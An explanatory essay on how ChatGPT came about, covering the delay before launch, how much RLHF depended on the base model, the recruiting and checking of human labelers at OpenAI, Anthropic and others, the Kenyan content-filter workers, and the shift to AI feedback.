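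OpenAI's login system also failed under the load, and the company ran short of graphics processors and database connections. Engineers rushed to bring faster code from research into the product. For weeks, users often saw a page with a humorous poem saying that ChatGPT was down. These failures suggest that OpenAI had not expected a hit. Turley first thought the usage dashboard was broken. On the second day, he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he expected the interest to fade.

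Schulman told Manke that he was surprised too, and suggested three explanations: ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it made things up slightly less often, perhaps just rarely enough to be useful, and people showed one another what they had done with it. This sharing depended on the Turley team's almost casual decision to let everyone in at once, free and without a waiting list. When millions of people try the same thing in the same week, they find uses for it that a small group of testers would not.

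### Where the ten months went

GPT-3.5 finished training early in 2022, and by March OpenAI had fine-tuned it and released the result to developers. The base model was therefore ready more than eight months before ChatGPT came out, so waiting for it can explain only the beginning of the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

New data and training took up most of that time. Schulman said his team worked on the assistant for most of the year, and several rounds of writing conversations, ranking replies and retraining could easily have taken the five months from March to August. The application took ten days to build, and the couple of months of prototyping before that overlapped with the work on the model, so the interface probably added little to the total.

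The delay from August to November is harder to break down by cause. Schulman says that friends and family already had the assistant, and that the team was already considering a public release, before he mentions GPT-4. If he described events in order, OpenAI had something it could have released about three months before it did. The team spent part of the delay merging the two datasets, which improved the model. The delay also came from people being busy with GPT-4 and from doubt about whether anyone would want a weaker model. Nobody has said how much each contributed, and the recollections aren't precise enough to work it out.

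Little evidence suggests that safety work determined the launch date. During the year, OpenAI trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests and added a filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content. Workers in Kenya had also labeled harmful text to help it build filters. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. But Schulman mentions no separate period of safety testing in his account of the year. According to the article that Willison quoted, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realize that ChatGPT had launched. Much of the safety work was probably part of the ordinary labeling and training, in which case it took some of those months but didn't cause a separate delay.

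### Could an outsider have built it?

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offered developers. "Not exactly," Schulman answered. He didn't remember whether GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning. If it had, he thought an outsider could have made something "decently close", but only with a fair amount of work.

One round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations wouldn't have been enough, because some excellent examples are beyond what a model can write, which makes them hard to imitate well. An outsider who didn't use reinforcement learning would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs and the model trained on the corrections. The edited outputs stay closer to what the model can already do. FeedME has the same advantage because the top-rated outputs it trains on all came from models.

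Schulman also mentioned the shortcut of putting a chat interface on the instruction-following model that OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT, almost certainly text-davinci-003. He thought the result would also have been fairly close to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry but worse at getting facts right and knowing its own limits, which gives a rough idea of what the chat data added. But an outsider would have had very little time to add a chat interface to it before ChatGPT appeared.

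*Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the Rachitsky interview, puts more weight on the product. It says that anyone could have built something similar because GPT-3.5 had been in the API for six months, and concludes that free access and a simple interface made the difference. Counting from the March release of text-davinci-002, it had been eight months. Schulman was asking how closely an outsider could match ChatGPT's behavior, and his answer is the better guide to that question because text-davinci-002 was trained with neither PPO nor the chat data.

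The price would have been a serious obstacle for an outsider, though. Text-davinci-002 was later listed at two cents per thousand tokens. At that price, a 4,000-token conversation would cost eight cents, and a million of them would cost $80,000. An outsider giving the service away would have had no income to cover this.

In a later interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman made the much bolder claim that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He was imagining people who already knew which methods would work, so his remark doesn't establish TeamDay's conclusion that the obstacle had been knowledge and conviction, not computing power.

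## How much the payoff depended on the pretrained model

Schulman told Patel that a base model can take on many personas and write many kinds of text, and that later training narrows it to one persona, a helpful assistant. OpenAI similarly said that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If this is right, RLHF can achieve little with a weak base model, however good the labels are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results across model sizes mostly fit this view, but they don't settle the question because those projects often changed the reward model or the labels along with the policy.

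### Answers the base model rarely gives

Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(g/β), where g is the extra reward the answer earns over the alternatives and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows how large g/β must be for an answer to reach even odds, and how often the starting model would produce the answer in a million samples, the number Huang and colleagues used in each training run. The third column uses their β of 0.05.

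| Starting probability | g/β needed for even odds | Extra reward needed | Expected appearances in a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 1.04 | 0.001 |

The main obstacle to a rare answer is that the policy learns only from answers it generates. If the starting model gives an answer one time in a billion, there is a 99.9% chance that a million samples won't include it. The penalty is a smaller obstacle, because an extra reward of 1.04 means only that people prefer the answer about 74% of the time, under the Bradley-Terry formula.

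An answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to reach. If it depends on a single token, and PPO multiplies that token's probability by 1.2 in each batch where the answer appears, the probability reaches 50% after about 34 such batches. A run of a million samples, at 512 per batch, has about 1,950 batches.

The calculation is too pessimistic when the policy can improve in steps. Suppose a good answer requires ten independent choices, and the starting model gets each one right one time in eight. It gets all ten right about once in a billion tries, so a policy rewarded only for that would almost certainly have nothing to learn from in a million samples. If the reward rises with each correct choice, the policy can learn the choices separately, because it gets each one right in about 125,000 of those samples. Reward models trained on human comparisons usually give partial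 credit, since people can prefer a slightly better answer to a slightly worse one.

In practice, training has moved policies far from their starting models. In the 2020 summarization project, one policy reached a KL divergence of 19 from the model it started from, which means that its summaries were, on average, about e^19, or 180 million, times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. The starting model would hardly ever have written summaries like these, but the policy got there in small steps.

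Changes in length and phrasing also add to the divergence, so that distance doesn't show that the policy learned anything difficult. Small steps can't supply missing knowledge. If a model never learned the date of a battle, rewarding it for good answers to other questions won't teach it that date.

WebGPT provides some evidence that selection alone can bring a large gain. Its best-of-64 system only selected from answers written by the supervised model, yet it beat the reinforcement learning policy.

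### Moving the starting point

Developers can train the base model on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. If this raises the probability of a good answer from one in a billion to one in 1,000, a million samples will contain about 1,000 good answers. Demonstrations also made good behavior more likely in Montezuma's Revenge in the 2018 Atari work and in WebGPT's use of browser commands.

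The method depends on the starting policy, which depends only partly on the base model. The base model also affects how many demonstrations it takes to make that policy good. In 2019, GPT-2 still summarized most Reddit posts inaccurately after training on far more than 60,000 human-written summaries. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to stop the GPT-3.5 chat assistant from claiming abilities it didn't have.

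These tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but he described the same pattern to Patel. A weaker model can learn to do almost anything with enough data, he said, though each skill may take a lot of effort. A stronger one may do the right thing with no examples. For instance, OpenAI had found that a model fine-tuned on text alone also behaved reasonably with images.

Developers now train models much further before reinforcement learning begins. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in 2026 that an intermediate stage of training on synthetic examples of reasoning takes a model 80% of the way to its final version, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast discussion. This is one researcher's estimate, and it concerns reasoning models, which mostly learn from answers that a computer can check, but it suggests that results credited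 to reinforcement learning can owe a lot to the stage just before it.

### What small models could do

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues shows a second way the base model matters. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model, so a weak base model leads to less accurate reward scores as well as worse text.

Huang and colleagues checked how often their reward models and GPT-3.5 preferred the same summary. The reward models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters agreed with GPT-3.5 about 73% and 77% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter models agreed only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The smallest reward models also did no better than chance on one batch of OpenAI's human comparisons.

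This probably explains why two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies wrote sentences without spaces. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and earned more reward than the other two even after the KL penalty, so the fault was in the reward model rather than in PPO. The policies with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released from the 2020 project.

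A small policy might have done well with a better reward model, as OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model did with one more than four times its size. In 2019, however, OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, so no reward model built from GPT-2 could be larger than that.

Small chat models also indicate what was possible at that size. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program that trains a chatbot from scratch. Willison (2025) reports that training for about four hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors cost about $100 and produced a model that could hold a conversation. Willison called one published example "almost coherent". The model needed about 12 hours of training to slightly outperform GPT-2.

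A model weaker than GPT-2 can therefore learn to take turns and respond to what the user said. Nanochat learns this from example conversations rather than human comparisons, so it isn't a test of RLHF. But it suggests that a chatbot built on GPT-2 in 2019 could have had the same basic format as ChatGPT, though it would have been much less useful because users also want correct facts and working code.

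### Ability or style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the strongest case for the importance of the base model in *LIMA* (2023). They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They got a capable assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which they didn't use.

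The token test that Huang and colleagues borrowed from Lin and colleagues (2024) seems to support the same conclusion. When given the fine-tuned model's partial answer, the base model usually ranked the fine-tuned model's next token first. The models differed mainly at the start of a summary and at the end, where the fine-tuned models stop and the base model keeps writing.

However, this test makes the change look smaller than it is. At each step the base model sees everything the fine-tuned model has already written, so it only has to continue a good summary. A few different tokens at the start can determine whether the rest is a summary at all. In one example, a Reddit user asked how to stop thinking about a friend. The 1-billion-parameter base model, writing on its own, repeated the post's title and then contradicted itself about whether the user was in a relationship.

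Some of what RLHF adds is style. It tends to make answers longer, and Lambert attributes this to training on the average preference of many labelers. But the gains can be large even when the base model stays much the same. By May 2024, the latest version of GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original in people's votes, and Schulman told Patel that most of the increase came from training after pretraining. A gap of 100 points means people prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. People can vote for a pleasant style as well as for correct answers, so the votes don't show how much of the gain was ability.

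Researchers have tested the question more directly on tasks with checkable answers. They often compare pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is. A model that solves each of two puzzles 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of 97%. If training makes it always solve the first puzzle and never the second, pass@16 falls to 50%. Its pass@1 still rises to 50%, because the model has become more reliable on the first puzzle without becoming able to solve any new ones.

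*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the disagreement over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts, and concluded that this training mostly strengthens reasoning the base model already tends to produce. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that it combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw both sudden breakthroughs and complete failures.

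Shen and colleagues studied this question in chess, where they could measure the probability a model gave to every legal move. They trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a previously unlikely correct move into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The share of puzzles solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose throughout, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) barely changed for the larger models.

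The unlikely moves are evidence that reinforcement learning does more than refine what a model already tends to do. They are still compatible with the limit on rare answers, because Shen and colleagues counted any move with a probability below 5% as unlikely. A move with a probability of 4% would come up about once in 25 attempts, far more often than once in a billion.

### Do stronger base models gain more?

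Shen and colleagues also used the chess models to test directly how the payoff depends on pretraining. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and measured each model's pretraining loss, which shows how badly it predicts human moves. Models with a lower loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most, where 1 would be an exact match between the two rankings. More reinforcement learning therefore didn't let the weaker models catch up.

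Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, while the number of parameters had a smaller effect. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They saved 14 versions of the model, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into its training on mostly mathematical text. The later versions gained more from reinforcement learning on math problems.

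*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that pretraining data mattered more than model size. When both were trained on the same 50 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters started out better at math than one with 1 billion, but it didn't gain much more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining raised its gain substantially. How often a base model could solve a problem within several attempts also predicted how well reinforcement learning would work.

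These experiments are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because a computer could check every answer and the chess puzzles gave no partial credit. A weaker model might improve more with human comparisons, which do give partial credit. Still, the results suggest that a "stronger" base model is one that already succeeds at the task occasionally, which may depend as much on its training data as on its size. GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-2 in both, and its training data included a lot of code.

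### Could it have happened in 2018 or 2019?

Schulman said in a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, that a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, which seems to point the other way. As TeamDay quotes him, he compared such an effort to nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, which one person wrote in half a year and ran on one machine. He also imagined a future ChatGPT in a single file that would collect its own text from the web and train in a day.

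Neither the design of the model nor data would have been an obstacle in 2019. According to Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-3 changed very little from GPT-2 apart from being able to process twice as much text at once. The web already held far more text than the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models.

Computing power was a bigger obstacle, and a few people could have run such a project only with a rich backer. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-3.5, but training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The V100, a leading graphics processor of those years, could do at most 125 trillion calculations a second. If each ran at 40 trillion in practice, 1,000 of them would have needed about three months. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, that comes to about $4.4 million.

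Training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 took OpenAI 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, according to figures from Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. In January 2026, Karpathy matched that model in about three hours on eight H100 processors, for $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he attributes the roughly 600-fold saving to better hardware and software.

Only part of that saving would have been available in 2019. Processor-hours fell by a factor of about 220, but an H100's peak speed is about eight times that of a TPU v3 chip, which leaves a factor of about 27 for better methods, software and data. If the same factor applied to GPT-3, 100 V100s could have trained it in about five weeks, for roughly $160,000.

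This estimate favors Schulman's claim. Savings on a small model may not carry over to one more than 100 times larger, and some of the new software works only on newer chips. GPT-3.5 was also better than GPT-3. But even if the true cost had been ten times higher, a well-funded group could have paid it in 2019, so his claim is plausible for that year.

People who already knew the recipe for training a model after pretraining could also have skipped most of the experimentation. Lambert estimates that developing such a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. The final runs for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, so even at the low end, development would have taken 650, or 18% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

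Schulman's claim challenges the idea that everyone had to wait for better hardware. A strong base model could have existed earlier if someone had known it was worth the money. The claim doesn't show that RLHF could have worked without such a model, since his imagined group would have spent nearly all its computing power building one.

In the same interview, Schulman discussed Universe, an OpenAI project that tried to train one general program on many games and web tasks with reinforcement learning. He called the idea deeply correct but perhaps a decade ahead of its time, because the system was unwieldy and what the models learned didn't carry over to new tasks.

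### The turn after GPT-3

The base model also influenced what people chose to work on. After Schulman led the development of PPO in 2017, his own team worked mainly on things other than language models for about three years. It turned to them only after GPT-3, although he told Patel that he already believed in larger models and more pretraining when OpenAI finished GPT-2.

Schulman's recollection covers only his own team. Ziegler, Stiennon and others at OpenAI applied PPO to GPT-2 in 2019, and Schulman wasn't an author of that paper or of the 2020 paper on summarization. So some researchers were willing to try RLHF on a model that could barely summarize a Reddit post. But Schulman's team went on to build WebGPT and ChatGPT, and it might have started sooner if GPT-2 had been more impressive. GPT-4 later drew OpenAI's attention away from the chat assistant.

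## Recruiting, training and checking the labelers

Even a strong base model needs good labels, and these became harder to collect as the tasks became more difficult. In 2017, a contractor could start after reading two sentences and playing a game for five minutes. By 2022, OpenAI tested applicants before hiring them, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic answered labelers' questions in chat rooms.

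| Project | Source of labelers | People | Human labels | Time per comparison | Agreement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and robots, 2017 | Contractors, some researchers | – | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 3 to 5 seconds | – | Costed at the US minimum wage |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Scale AI | – | Up to 60,000 per task | – | 38% and 44% with researchers, choosing from four | – |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | At least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | Roughly 2 minutes | 77% with researchers, choosing from two | Hourly, rate unknown |
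| WebGPT, 2021 | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 | 21,548 comparisons | About 10 minutes | 73% between labelers | Hourly, rate unknown |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | 33,207 rankings | – | 73% between labelers | Rate unknown |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | About 30 regulars, plus others | About 162,000 comparisons | – | 63% with researchers | Aimed well above California's minimum wage |

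In the Atari project, Christiano and colleagues could check human labels against the game's hidden score, but contractors still caused problems. The researchers suspected that contractors labeling the same run judged clips inconsistently and worked at such uneven rates that labels bunched up in a few parts of the game.

A summary has no hidden score to check labels against, so the language projects measured how often people agreed. Labelers who agree with the researchers are probably applying the researchers' standard, while labelers who agree only with each other may share a different one.

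### Scale AI's benchmark questions, 2019

For the GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI bought its labels from Scale AI, a company that manages many freelance labelers. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four outputs, and Scale sent back the labeler's choice. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. Questions that several of them answered the same way became benchmark questions with known answers. Scale then mixed these with real questions, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly.

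This system had two weaknesses. The benchmark questions used outputs from the base model, so as the policy changed, freelancers could more easily tell them apart from real questions. The benchmark answers also came mostly from agreement among Scale's own labelers, and only sometimes from the researchers. If those labelers had all favored copied sentences because these are quick to check, a freelancer who did the same would have passed. OpenAI had asked for fast turnaround, which made such problems harder to catch.

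In an earlier version, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10, and these ratings were even harder to check. Good labelers could use the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the outputs changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, labelers could fool the filter with simple strategies.

To measure quality afterward, Ziegler and colleagues took questions that five labelers had already answered, 100 from each of two tasks, and had two of the authors answer each one. On Reddit summaries, two authors chose the same output 61% of the time, an author and a labeler 38%, and two labelers 46%. On the sentiment task, the rates were 62%, 44% and 38%, in the same order. These figures come from the paper's appendix, which is a better source than the main text because it reports all three pairings with margins of error. The main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries as the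 agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix lists those as the rates between two labelers.

### Four choices against two

The 38% agreement rate from 2019 isn't directly comparable to the 77% from 2020. A labeler choosing at random matches someone else 25% of the time when there are four outputs, as in 2019, and 50% of the time when there are two, as in 2020.

A simple model allows a rough conversion. Suppose each person either recognizes the best output or guesses at random. If both people recognize it in a share s of cases, and there are n outputs, then

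agreement = s + (1 − s)/n

For two authors choosing among four summaries, 61% agreement gives s = 0.48. With the same s and two summaries, they would agree 74% of the time. For an author and a labeler, 38% agreement gives s = 0.17, or about 59% agreement with two summaries. These conversions are approximate because people don't guess exactly as the calculation assumes, and agreement also depends on how similar the outputs are.

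The model also helps distinguish careless labelers from labelers with a different standard. If Scale's labelers had simply been guessing more often than the authors, two of them should have agreed on the best Reddit summary about 30% of the time. They agreed 46% of the time, so they were probably applying a standard the authors didn't share. On sentiment, the model predicts 35%, close to the actual 38%, so careless labeling could explain most of the disagreement there.

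A reward model can average out labelers' random mistakes over thousands of comparisons, but it will learn a preference for the wrong thing if the labelers share it, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the Reddit summaries.

### The rebuilt operation, 2020

For the next project, the OpenAI researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and included a glossary of Reddit slang.

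OpenAI recruited this larger group through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so labelers didn't earn more by rushing.

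Stiennon and colleagues built their own website for comparing summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, a labeler read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This step exposed ambiguous sentences that the labeler might have overlooked after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and marked a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

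Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare answers and show labelers where they disagreed. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls to discuss particular disagreements. They kept good labelers throughout the project and dismissed the worst performers. To check whether the labelers' standards were drifting, they repeatedly included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one supervised model, which stayed the same throughout. The human-written summaries won a roughly constant share of these comparisons.

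In 2020, labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole training set, labelers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time. Researchers' agreement with each other had hardly changed from the converted 2019 figure, but labelers' agreement with researchers had risen from about 59% to at least 73%. Some of that gain may come from the way OpenAI counted, because the 2020 rates leave out cases in which either person had no preference.

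Much of the remaining disagreement was reasonable. In one post, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out most of the story. Four labelers preferred the first summary and three preferred the second. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%.

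The benefit of continuous checking is less clear. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover more summaries. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't improve the reward model, and removing low-confidence answers made it worse. These results suggest that OpenAI gained more from teaching everyone the same standard than from removing mistakes afterward. However, the tests only removed labels from labelers who had already passed training, so they don't show what untrained labelers would have produced.

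### Choosing people for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's labelers had to judge almost any request, including offensive ones, so OpenAI added a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues assessed candidates in four ways:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs
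- how well they answered a small set of sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by judgment. They couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so they included the last question to help them find labelers who together could recognize offense in many settings.

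About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale, produced the training data and did most of the evaluations. For each prompt, they first rated every output separately and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the outputs, and OpenAI encouraged them to mark ties. OpenAI kept the group small to make it easier to stay in close contact with the contractors, who were doing the work full-time.

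These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers who did not take the screening test and produced no training data. This second group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent. Consistency wasn't the screening's only purpose, though, and labelers can agree with each other when they have all missed the same offensive remark.

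The researchers also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of the labelers it was trained on. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small gap means that most of what the models learned applied to new labelers, though the new labelers came from much the same pool.

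The labelers were not very representative of the public. In a voluntary survey of 19 InstructGPT labelers, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. In a survey of 21 labelers on the 2020 project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Both surveys were so small that one person accounts for about five percentage points.

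In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 labelers said their pay was fair and the other two were neutral. OpenAI didn't publish the pay rate. The survey was anonymous, but people who depend on a client for work may still hesitate to complain, and unhappy labelers may have left before the survey took place.

### Crowdworkers at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic put much less effort into checking labels. Bai and colleagues started with U.S. workers who had the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied, sophisticated subjects, expecting them to be better judges of answers too. They vetted people from Upwork in a similar way and ended up with about 30 regular workers.

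They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their data as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. In the simple guessing model, that gives s = 0.26, almost the same as for Scale's labelers on the sentiment task in 2019.

Anthropic's assistant worked anyway, so RLHF evidently doesn't need workers to agree closely with researchers. This is probably because many of the workers' errors were random. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained on the workers' choices. Anthropic also had a much larger model and more comparisons than OpenAI had in 2019, so its success doesn't show that loose checking would have worked for OpenAI then.

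The workers shared some errors, however. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If they missed bad links, which take seconds to check, they were unlikely to catch subtler fabrications.

Anthropic aimed to pay all its labelers well above California's minimum wage, which was $15 an hour for larger employers in 2022. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so its workers earned less per hour when a model responded slowly. After workers pointed this out in the company's chat channel, Anthropic raised the rate for those tasks. Paying by the task also encouraged shorter conversations. About half the regular group came from Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced at least 80% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

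At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues got more consistent judgments by asking about specific rules. DeepMind's policy was to pay participants at least the local living wage, and an independent ethics committee reviewed the pay.

Specialist labeling companies were also improving. Surge AI, founded in 2020, focused on language tasks that need careful reading. For WebGPT, OpenAI started with 10 contractors from Upwork and then added 46 through Surge. Those 46 supplied about three-quarters of the data. Still, just five contractors produced about half of it, so the dataset strongly reflected their tastes. Surge later said Anthropic had used its labelers to train Claude.

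### Sama and the content filters

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya, employed by the San Francisco outsourcing company Sama, had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI. OpenAI used their labels to build a tool that detects such text, to filter ChatGPT's outputs and help remove toxic passages from future training data. This is the best-known labeling work connected with ChatGPT, but the workers were not comparing a chatbot's answers, and their labels did not train ChatGPT's reward model.

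OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. It agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. It also said the $12.50 covered its other costs, including buildings and benefits.

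All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They could see counselors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to work quickly made them rare. Sama disputed this and said counseling was available at any time. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate OpenAI project to collect violent and sexual images had brought in some illegal material.

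OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to its detection tool and said that classifying harmful material was necessary to keep it out of training data. It said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty. It blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images and said it had not asked for them.

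The reply doesn't settle who was responsible, since OpenAI chose the supplier and the material. The case also shows how little the research papers reveal about harm to the people who work on a product. The InstructGPT paper reports that its labelers enjoyed their work, but a different group was doing the most distressing work under another contract.

### Whether OpenAI could have started sooner

Most of what OpenAI used in 2020 was available in 2017. Upwork, Lionbridge and Scale were already operating, and a website for comparing two pieces of text is not difficult to build. For years, search companies had trained contractors to make subjective judgments. Google published its full guidelines for search raters in 2015, and they ran to well over 100 pages.

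Labs could readily afford the labeling. WebGPT's comparisons and demonstrations took about 5,150 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is roughly $130,000 before suppliers' fees, far less than the cost of training GPT-3. Researchers' time was probably scarcer than money, because they had to write instructions, answer questions and do many of the comparisons themselves.

In 2019, OpenAI paid Scale for labelers but had to define a good summary itself. Scale could check whether freelancers agreed with its trusted labelers, but only OpenAI's researchers could judge whether the trusted labelers had understood the task. The 2020 team learned to do this by comparing summaries themselves and arguing about the results.

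Researchers could have tested instructions, trained labelers and measured agreement without a better language model, by using pairs of human-written summaries of the same article. Many such summaries existed by 2017. But there was little reason to do this before a model could write summaries worth comparing, and some problems appear only when people judge a model's particular mistakes.

The published record suggests that OpenAI took about a year to learn how to get good labels. It reported poor agreement in September 2019 and good agreement in September 2020, though it had also changed the model and much of the training. Anthropic published its results about 16 months after its founding, with lighter checks and poorer agreement. A company starting in 2021 could copy OpenAI's published procedure or hire Surge. Starting earlier might therefore have saved OpenAI some months, but labeling skill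 alone can't explain a delay of several years.

### Replacing labelers with AI feedback

Once a model can judge answers about as well as a labeler, a developer can use the model to compare answers instead. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in December 2022, guiding the model's choices with a written list of principles. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and another on a language model's comparisons. People preferred each policy's summaries to those of a supervised model about 70% of the time, and liked the two policies' summaries equally when comparing them directly.

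AI feedback is also much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs at least $1, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $65,000 or more from people and less than $650 from a model. He describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as the reverse. A model gives consistent answers, but it may favor a particular style, and a policy trained on its choices will learn the same bias.

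By 2025 and 2026, AI judges were common in research, but this doesn't show that people are unnecessary. Raghavendra and colleagues still trained on OpenAI's original human comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues treated a model's preferences as correct by definition.

Companies rarely say how much of their preference data comes from people, but they have kept paying for human work. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Reuters reported the following month that Surge had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024.

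Much of this spending went to different work, as developers increasingly hired programmers, doctors and other specialists to write difficult problems, solve them, and set out what a good answer must contain. OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked. Models took over many of the routine comparisons that Upwork contractors had made in 2020.

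## Collecting preferences continuously or in batches

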